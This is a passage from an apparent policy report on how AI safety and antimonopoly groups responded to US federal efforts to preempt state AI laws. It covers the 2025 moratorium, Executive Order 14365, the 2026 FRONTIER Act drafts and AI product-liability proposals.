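That last point is an antimonopoly argument, and it has some merit, but states can address it by exempting small companies, as SB 53 largely does. The complaint applies better to Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, because that law put duties on both AI developers and ordinary businesses that used AI to choose borrowers or job candidates.

The argument for a pause is weaker for the 2025 moratorium because it would have lasted a decade. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. He argued that a moratorium without a plan for federal action would be "the worst of both worlds", with no state laws and no national policy. His comments appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. By early 2026, supporters such as Alliance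 for the Future were asking for something "targeted" and "temporary", which is easier to defend.

### The Senate versions and the 99–1 vote

The budget bill could pass the Senate without 60 votes only if its provisions satisfied the Byrd rule, which excludes measures that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A simple ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore wrote a version that required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted certain federal broadband funds.

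The funds came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. In a second letter to senators, on 25 June, Demand Progress and many of the May signers called this "budgetary blackmail" and said that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable".

The financial condition also undermined the case for uniformity. A later version offered states a share of $500 million in new funds. California could have turned down its share and kept its laws, while a poorer state might have felt it had to accept. The country would still have had a patchwork of state laws, with residents' protection depending partly on how badly their state needed the money.

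In the last days of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws and laws that protect people's names, voices and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn wanted to save several laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

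That condition could have cancelled much of the exemption. A law against AI voice clones burdens AI because AI causes the problem, so a company could have argued in court that the burden was disproportionate. More than 130 organisations made this objection in a letter to Senate leaders on 30 June. They may have been too sure that the ELVIS Act would fail the test, since a judge could have found its burden justified. Even so, states would have had to defend their laws one at a time against companies with large legal budgets.

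Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in moving to strike the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against. The moratorium had been less unpopular in the Senate than this margin suggests, because senators who liked the idea gained little by voting for it once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed. It also had support in the House, which had passed a stricter version six weeks earlier.

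### The defence bill

In November 2025 Trump again called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Demand Progress organised a new letter from more than 250 groups, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA*, dated 19 November 2025. It repeated most of the May letter and added a complaint that Republicans were using a must-pass bill to revive an idea the Senate had just rejected.

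Six days later, 36 attorneys general told Congress in a letter that states needed to be able to respond quickly to scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. The attorneys general of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah, two of them Republicans, led the effort (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025). Those of Tennessee, Louisiana and South Carolina also signed, which made it hard to dismiss the letter as a Democratic project. The signers proposed that federal and state officials develop rules together, rather than asking Congress to stay out of AI.

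In early December, Republican leaders gave up on adding the ban to the defence bill. They would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and they could not count on all of their own members.

### Who signed the letters

Only a few signers belonged to either camp. The table lists the clearest cases and leaves out the groups in between, such as Demand Progress and Public Citizen, which signed several of the letters.

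| Letter | Signers | AI safety groups | Antimonopoly groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, to the House | Over 140 | Encode, ARI | American Economic Liberties Project, Economic Security Project Action, Institute for Local Self-Reliance |
| 30 June, to the Senate | Over 130 | Encode, ARI, Future of Life Institute | American Economic Liberties Project, Economic Security Project Action, Open Markets Institute, Tech Oversight Project |
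| 19 November, on the defence bill | Over 250 | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | American Economic Liberties Project, Economic Security Project Action, Institute for Local Self-Reliance, Open Markets Institute, Tech Oversight Project |

Economic Security Project Action is the lobbying affiliate of the Economic Security Project. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance campaigns against corporate concentration on behalf of local businesses and communities, and the Alliance for Secure AI warns the public about the risks of advanced AI. ARI did not sign the November letter, but it continued to oppose the proposal by publicising an appeal against it from 290 state lawmakers.

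The American Economic Liberties Project and Economic Security Project Action signed all three letters against preemption, as did Encode, and the Open Markets Institute signed two. These signatures are better evidence of agreement between the two camps than those on the June 2025 whistleblower letter, which only one antimonopoly group, the Tech Oversight Project, signed. Antimonopoly groups evidently cared more about keeping state AI laws than about protecting AI whistleblowers, perhaps because the moratorium threatened laws they already used.

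### The reasons they gave

Readers can learn little about each camp's motives from the letters, because every signer endorsed the same text. Catastrophic risk took up only part of one sentence in the May and November letters, which mostly concerned discrimination, children, health care and accountability.

The American Economic Liberties Project objected to the power of Big Tech. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress made a similar objection in the group's *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025), calling the ban a "giveaway to Big Tech CEOs" and urging House leaders to listen to the public as well as to their campaign donors.

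Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, according to the privacy group EPIC. Some free-market organisations also had principled reasons to prefer national rules. Peterson-Cassin therefore exaggerated when she said in November, according to Demand Progress, that only Big Tech executives and the allies they had "bought" wanted such a ban.

In its public statement, Encode warned about deepfake pornography and AI scams aimed at older people, and argued that states had to be able to respond to risks that emerged quickly. It did not mention human extinction or biological weapons. Encode works on both of the harms it named, but it also had a strategic reason to emphasise them, because even senators who were undecided about rogue AI already had constituents who had received scam calls.

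Safety groups had more to lose from a ban than their statements suggested. In June 2025 no state had enacted a frontier safety law, and the moratorium would have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act pointless before they took effect. By November SB 53 was law, so a ban in the defence bill would have cancelled the safety camp's largest legislative success weeks before the law's main duties began.

The antimonopoly camp had interests at stake well beyond frontier AI. The research group Data & Society warned that the moratorium would stop states from regulating landlords' use of algorithms to set rents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. When many landlords use the same software, it can draw on all their data and may help them keep rents high without speaking to one another. A state law against such software serves much the same purpose as a law against price-fixing, but the moratorium would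 have treated it as a restriction on AI.

### How much the two camps mattered

The moratorium would probably have failed in the Senate even if no group from either camp had signed a letter. Those groups made up at most about one in twenty signers, and other opponents had more influence over the Republican senators whose votes were in doubt. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, as did 40 attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers from both parties. A Republican senator could much more easily dismiss a letter from Greenpeace, which signed all three, than a letter from her own governor.

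Child-safety groups were especially well placed to influence Blackburn. The June letter's signers included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, several organisations run by bereaved parents, and Thorn, which fights the sexual exploitation of children. Their objections covered the same issues as the exemptions she had tried to negotiate. After they rejected the compromise, she could hardly present it as a victory for children.

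Unions with large memberships opposed the moratorium. The Teamsters called it "a disaster for communities and working people" and accused Congress of giving special treatment to a select few. Their objection to favours for a few companies resembles the antimonopoly case, although the union was also defending its members' jobs. Unions representing service workers, teachers, nurses and musicians signed the May letter, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined in November.

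Conservatives made some of the same arguments. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, warned that the ban threatened state efforts to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses" and offered no federal safeguards in their place. Distrust of large technology companies therefore extended well beyond the antimonopoly organisations, and Republican senators could oppose the ban on those grounds without agreeing with the Open Markets Institute about breaking up Amazon.

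The two camps probably contributed more by organising letters than by signing them. Encode and ARI led the June letter with Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance, and helped assemble its coalition in the final hours of negotiation over the budget bill. The antimonopoly groups played a less visible part, since the May and November letters were convened by Demand Progress, which is close to that camp but not squarely in it. None of this shows that the organisers changed any senator's vote.

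### Why a ban united people with no common replacement

Groups can oppose a proposal together without agreeing on an alternative. Suppose a safety group's first choice is a federal agency that licenses powerful models, while an antimonopoly group's first choice is a law that separates cloud companies from AI labs. Each group prefers the existing mix of state laws to the other's plan. They could never write a federal bill together, but if both rank the moratorium last, they can sign a joint letter against it, and defeating it leaves each free to pursue its own plan.

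The signers of the May letter wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but that "we are united" on the moratorium.

The ban's breadth also made the coalition against it larger. The House text covered nearly every kind of AI law for ten years, so it threatened musicians' unions, fair-housing groups and parents as well as Encode and ARI. A moratorium limited to frontier models would have worried Encode and ARI but given the others little reason to join them. Cruz and Blackburn tried to shrink the coalition by exempting the laws that mattered most to artists and parents, but those groups didn't trust the offer because of its "undue or disproportionate burden" test.

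A more carefully drafted proposal could divide such a coalition. If Congress fully protected child safety laws and preempted only state rules on model development, many of the 250 groups would have little reason to oppose it. If Congress also offered federal safety duties in return, safety groups would have to decide whether those duties were worth losing SB 53, a choice they face with the federal bills of 2026.

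### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump directed federal agencies to use powers they already had from Congress or the Constitution that might substitute for the failed legislation.

Most directly, the order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. According to LawAI, the order suggested that the task force argue either that existing federal regulations preempted a state's law or that the law violated the "dormant" Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred this second doctrine from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

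The theory is hard to win with. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all of the pork came from other states. A state could make much the same defense of an AI law that applies equally to local and outside companies. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called the order's plan a "hodgepodge" of "faulty legal theories", according to Roll Call (2026).

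The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and set conditions that could deny some remaining BEAD funds to states with such laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC instruction was the greatest threat to the frontier safety laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure.

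Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a national law for Congress. Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* notes that this proposal was supposed to spare state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI. Those subjects had caused Republicans trouble in the summer. The exceptions applied only to the proposed law and did not stop the task force from suing over any state law.

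### What happened to the order in 2026

The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that its "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The other agencies moved more slowly.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
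|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January | Began on 9 January |
| Commerce list of onerous state laws | 11 March | Missed the deadline; still overdue on 24 April |
| Conditions on broadband funds | 11 March | Missed the deadline; still overdue on 24 April |
| FTC statement on preemption | 11 March | Draft appeared on 1 July |
| Proposal for a national law | None | Four-page framework in March |

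The delays mattered because later steps in the order depended on earlier ones. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) notes that the FCC's work was not due to start until Commerce had identified the laws to target. The law firm Baker Botts expected the task force to wait for Commerce to refer a law, then sue, and then persuade a judge to block it.

The administration's clearest success came in Colorado, whose law was the only one the order singled out. The law required developers and users of AI in areas such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while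 allowing discrimination meant to promote diversity.

No judge decided whether that was right. The state, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case because Colorado's legislature might soon replace the law, according to StateScoop. On 27 April a magistrate judge agreed and paused enforcement. On 14 May Polis signed a narrower law that dropped many of the provisions xAI had challenged. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* explains that the new law relies more on notifying people that a company is using AI.

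Federal pressure probably hastened this retreat, but Colorado was already moving in that direction. Months before Trump's order, legislators failed to agree on changes in a 2025 special session and instead postponed the law from February to June 2026 (Arnold & Porter 2026). Polis then convened companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools to negotiate a replacement. He signed the new law, and had wanted a national moratorium all along.

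The FTC's draft statement did even less to override state laws. The agency reasoned that a state law forcing an AI company to distort its model's answers in effect deceives consumers, and so conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that this reasoning is flawed because a company could obey both laws by telling customers how it had adjusted the model. Moriarty adds that the FTC never said any existing state law conflicted with federal law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier described the type of preemption he now needed as "an incoherent doctrine".

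The administration also gave some support to a legal challenge in Minnesota that failed, at least at first. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images, with penalties of up to $500,000. Only one of the 198 lawmakers who voted opposed the bill. xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, though it took no position on whether the judge should block this law.

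On 4 September the judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", and that xAI's delay of nearly three months before suing suggested it faced no urgent harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The ruling is weak evidence of how a frontier safety law would fare in court, because xAI did not dispute the harm Minnesota was trying to prevent, and a developer could more easily dispute the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic.

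A California case concerns a law that is closer to the disclosure laws both camps support. In December 2025, xAI sued over the law, which makes developers publish information about their training data. A court refused to block that law too, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. If the appeals court agrees that forced disclosure violates xAI's freedom of speech, developers could try the same argument against SB 53.

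States kept legislating despite the threat of lawsuits. JD Supra's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, and that nearly two dozen attorneys general urged the FCC that same day not to preempt state laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, promised to continue with his own AI proposals. Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI more than before the order, though lawmakers had retreated from some of the broadest proposals.

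The order may have had more influence in Republican-controlled states. Axios reported that the White House had contacted legislators there to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. Such contacts leave no court record, and bills that never reach a vote are easy to miss, so judging the order by how many laws survived in court understates its effect.

Many state officials still wanted Congress to act. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked it to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Minnesota's Keith Ellison, who joined the request, had spent the summer defending his state's AI law against xAI.

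## The 2026 federal bills that combine safety duties with preemption

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without giving safety advocates anything in return, so they lost nothing by opposing it. In 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the House members behind the Great American AI Act, offered binding federal duties for frontier developers. Safety groups had to decide how much state power they would give up for those duties, while antimonopoly groups had to decide whether they could trust a single federal regulator.

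Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing AI security risks and trying to preempt state safety laws when, in April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in what officials said and did afterwards. Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and the House draft followed within days, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

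### The June draft

Three Republicans and three Democrats released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Its rules for frontier developers closely followed the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and all frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as in California. The main addition was federally licensed auditors, who would check every six months whether large developers were doing enough about catastrophic risk.

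In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. The ban would last three years. States could still apply general laws, and could still regulate how companies distribute, offer or use AI systems after release.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state could clearly require a company to tell children that they are talking to a chatbot. If the state also required the company to train the chatbot not to encourage self-harm, the company could argue that this requirement regulated development. FPF expected the clause to most affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and to create uncertainty about other state laws.

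Antimonopoly advocates had less to lose from this clause than from the moratorium. A state law against rent-setting software regulates how landlords use a system, so the clause would probably not have preempted it. The U.S. House draft also had a section on the National AI Research Resource, the federal computing programme that began as a counterweight to Big Tech.

The draft still drew broad opposition. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline overstates the bill, which would have left most consumer protection law in place. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

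Roll Call reported that two safety groups, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the preemption clause. According to Mollenkamp, ARI's Brad Carson complained that the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. Encode, Public Citizen and Demand Progress also opposed the clause, and worked with ARI on the petition drive in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against federal preemption.

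Even three years of preemption could matter, because Dario Amodei had argued in 2025 that AI could change the world within two. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he still judged it worse than no bill because of its effect on state laws.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier safety part of the draft and introduced it on 21 July as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

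| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
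| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed organisation for continuing safety assessments |

The spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sold little, which California's revenue test can miss. It would also exempt most start-ups, as antimonopoly advocates would want. But officials could raise the thresholds, not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

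The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments go further than anything in the state laws. Illinois auditors will check whether a company keeps its own promises. An assessor under the Act would also judge whether those promises are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate.

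An unfavourable opinion would not automatically stop anything. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a company must make corrections. Companies would also choose and pay their own assessors, which might trouble a group like AI Now. The bill tries to limit this problem with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual study of the assessors' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.

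If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new written finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison. Unlike under an ordinary licensing system, developers would not need permission in advance.

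Safety advocates have reason to welcome this power, but antimonopoly advocates have reason to be wary of it because a secretary could take one company's best model off the market while its competitors kept selling theirs. Courts could not review the order while it was provisional, except on constitutional claims. The bill provides some protection against favouritism by requiring the secretary to notify Congress within three days and barring any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds by another route.

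The July bill omits two sections of the June draft. The whistleblower section covered the policy on which the two camps had most clearly agreed in principle, and the public computing section covered a subject that had mattered to Economic Security California Action in SB 53. By concentrating on catastrophic risk, Obernolte and Trahan made their bill easier to defend as a safety measure but left antimonopoly groups with less to gain from it.

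### Does a stricter state reporting rule survive?

The new preemption clause covers only developer disclosures, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting, and only as they relate to catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. The clause is narrower than the June version, but harsher on state laws within the three subjects it covers.

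Suppose a state requires frontier developers to tell its attorney general within 24 hours if someone steals a model's weights, even if the theft has not hurt anyone. This requirement would be stricter than any of the three existing state laws.

| Federal proposal | Could the state enforce its 24-hour rule? | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House version | No, for ten years | None |
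| June 2026 draft | Probably not, for three years | Report within 15 days |
| July 2026 FRONTIER Act | No, with no end date | Report within 72 hours |
| Trahan's November revision | Yes, if the bill's wording preserves stricter state laws as intended | A national minimum |

Under the moratorium, the rule would have been unenforceable because the state wrote it specifically for AI. Under the June draft, a company would argue that securing weights is part of developing a model. The state could reply that a model already on sale is no longer in development, and might win. The July bill removes the argument because it explicitly forbids state rules on reporting "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights". The bill also has no expiry date.

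The federal replacement is still better than California's current rule. SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured, while the July bill has no such condition. The July bill would also require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face hack, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

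A safety advocate could therefore support the July bill because it is stronger than California's current reporting rule, or oppose it because it is weaker than one a state might pass next year.

### What states would give up

Trahan presented the bill as a single national standard, and her colleague Scott Peters contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The three state frontier laws are already much alike, so the more important effect of preemption would be to stop a fourth state from passing a stricter one.

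When writing the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan could draw on ideas that states had already worked out. The bill's 72-hour deadline, which replaced the 15 days in the June draft, matches those of New York and Illinois. Its annual audit resembles the one Illinois had just enacted. Its register of large developers resembles programmes in New York and Illinois that FPF had noted were missing from the June draft. A permanent ceiling would stop states from developing such ideas for the riskiest AI models, and Congress seldom updates technology laws quickly.

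There are also strong reasons for federal regulation. Federal officials can use classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which a state office generally cannot, and an order to suspend a model should apply nationwide. But neither reason justifies preventing a state from asking for a report sooner.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law, for up to $1 million per violation per day. But under the bill, the Commerce Department "may" write the rules for opting in; it is not required to, and it has no deadline. If the US attorney general sued a developer, states could not start their own cases over the same violations, and any state case already under way would pause. A weak federal settlement could then end a strong state case. Antimonopoly advocates fear something close to this when they warn against relying on one enforcer.

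State powers would end before the federal system was ready. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The department would then have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks. The duty to hire a licensed assessor would begin a year after the department licensed the first assessor able to take clients, so it would never begin if an administration licensed nobody.

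The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that studies AI auditing, asked Trahan and Obernolte to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. This small amendment would give companies that want preemption a reason to press the department to do its work on time.

The wording may also cause litigation. The bill bars states from enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's duties predate the federal act and so are not new. The sponsors plainly intended the bill to cover those duties, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets.

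Some of SB 53 would probably survive. The preemption clause does not mention public computing or employee protections, so California could still build CalCompute, and a worker fired for reporting a catastrophic danger would still have a claim. But the clause would preempt the law's disclosure and incident rules, which Encode and the Secure AI Project had worked hardest for.

### Who changed position in July

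Public Knowledge moved most clearly from opposition to support. In June it opposed the draft because the preemption clause would have kept states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. It later backed the FRONTIER Act, which Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, called "the best proposal (so far)". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, the bill's narrower preemption had answered the group's central concern.

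That account comes from a sponsor seeking support for a bill, and it omits that the July bill would still bar states from requiring disclosure or evaluation of catastrophic risks. Public Knowledge seems to have accepted that loss because federal rules would impose similar requirements and states would keep their authority in other areas. This was a reasonable exchange for a consumer group with many other concerns, but a group that works mainly on catastrophic risk would be giving up more.

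Safety groups responded more favorably than they had in June but still wanted changes. In *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, called the new bill "meaningfully better" but said that important issues remained. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now considered it imperfect but the strongest federal frontier bill so far. ARI titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

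Bullock changed his mind the most. He had judged the June draft worse than nothing, but he called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws and thought passing it would be difficult. His reversal suggests that the scope of preemption was decisive for at least some safety experts. However, Obernolte and Trahan had also strengthened the bill's audits and given the secretary of commerce emergency powers, and those changes may have influenced him too.

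None of the ten statements in Trahan's collection came from the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project or the Tech Oversight Project. This does not show that they opposed the bill, because a sponsor collects only praise. All three had signed the November 2025 letter against putting a ban on state laws into the defence bill. But that ban came with no federal safety duties, so the letter is weak evidence of what preemption they would accept in exchange for such duties.

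Some of the praise in the collection might make an antimonopoly group uneasy. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the FRONTIER Act light-touch and liked it because it would regulate a handful of companies and "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". Advocates of separating cloud companies from AI laboratories want much heavier rules for that handful, though the bill would not stop Congress from adding them later.

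In public, therefore, these groups disagreed more within their camps than between them. In June, safety groups, consumer groups and Demand Progress had all resisted preemption. In July, some of the same people decided that the terms had become acceptable or nearly so, while ARI held out for more. They disagreed about how far to trust federal regulators and how likely Congress was to produce a better bill. Safety advocates may accept the available federal duties if they expect a disaster soon, or wait if they expect state laws to improve.

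### Other bargains in the autumn

Press reports in September described a Senate draft that combined preemption with a duty of care for developers and a power to block dangerous models. A federal duty of care would restore something safety advocates lost when SB 53 replaced SB 1047. It would appeal to them more than another set of disclosure rules, since three states already have such rules.

Whether the Senate draft would be a good bargain depends on who could enforce the duty. If a victim or a state could sue a developer for breaking it, states would keep a way to respond to dangers Congress had not foreseen. If only a federal agency could enforce it, a president could make it meaningless by appointing officials who never did so. The power to block models has the same weakness. It could stop a disaster, but if federal officials declined to use it, a state that had lost its own authority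 could do nothing.

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. AI safety advocates widely criticised it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. The criticism is evidence against antimonopoly advocates' suspicion that the safety movement serves the largest laboratories, since it was directed at the one with the most safety-conscious reputation. The episode also supports another of their suspicions, that companies ask for regulation in general and then try to soften the actual text.

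### A federal floor as the compromise

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have capped the duties states could impose. The update would set the same minimum duties for every frontier developer and let states keep or add stricter ones.

Some companies want preemption so that they don't have to file the same report three times. A federal floor, which sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, could satisfy them because the three state laws already accept a suitable federal standard for some duties. California's law, for example, would probably accept a federal rule that required reports within 72 hours and covered theft that injured no one. Other companies want preemption to stop states from passing tougher laws, which a floor would still allow.

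This bargain is far easier for both camps to accept. Safety advocates would get national duties and could still seek further ones from states such as California and New York. Antimonopoly advocates would keep many enforcers, so a company that captured the Commerce Department would still have to deal with the states. They might even have reason to endorse the federal duties, which would fall mainly on the largest companies.

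A floor would have difficulty getting enough votes. Trump has repeatedly asked for one national standard, and Republicans who supported the July bill because it offered one may not want a floor. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in July that Congress needed a bill that could "actually pass" and become law. A floor might win over a few conservatives who, like Roy, reject preemption altogether, but it would probably lose more supporters than it gained.

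Congress could also compromise by combining the June draft's expiry date with the July bill's narrow scope. If preemption also took effect only once the federal duties were in force, states would lose power over only a few subjects, for a few years, and not until a working replacement existed. When that period ended, Congress would have to justify continuing the federal system. Safety groups that would reject permanent preemption might accept this, though companies would press for an extension and might well get it.

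### Before the new Congress

Neither chamber had passed any of these bills by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee can also review parts of it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's November summary could be the starting point, but its promise to preserve stricter state laws will mean little until she publishes the text, because courts apply the words of a statute.

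Her proposal also competes with others in Congress. On the same day as her summary, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a broad, bipartisan safety bill. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

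An outline is easier to support than a bill because the divisive clauses are usually in the details. The July FRONTIER Act is specific enough to be a shared policy, but its sponsors publicised support from safety groups, think tanks and Public Knowledge, and none from the specialist antimonopoly organisations. Trahan could test whether a floor would win those organisations' support by asking them to endorse the full text before she reintroduces it.

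## Liability for harm and the restructuring of OpenAI

Liability law lets an injured person sue without waiting for a federal agency to act. AI safety and antimonopoly advocates both have reason to support this, but they have worked together little on liability bills. They worked together more closely to oppose OpenAI's plan to change its corporate form.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to hurt himself. His parents could argue that a careful developer would have tested for this before release. If the developer ran every sensible test and still missed the danger, the parents would probably lose.

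Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a dangerous defect in its product, even if it took every possible care. Parents can sue the maker of a faulty toy car under this rule, but courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

The law is even less certain for AI agents, which act with little supervision. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, and "no one could be liable under current law".

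### What the AI LEAD Act would do

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an explicit promise about the product, or selling a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the last is strict liability. It would apply to foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and to victims who bought nothing from the developer.

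Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says this may raise due process concerns.

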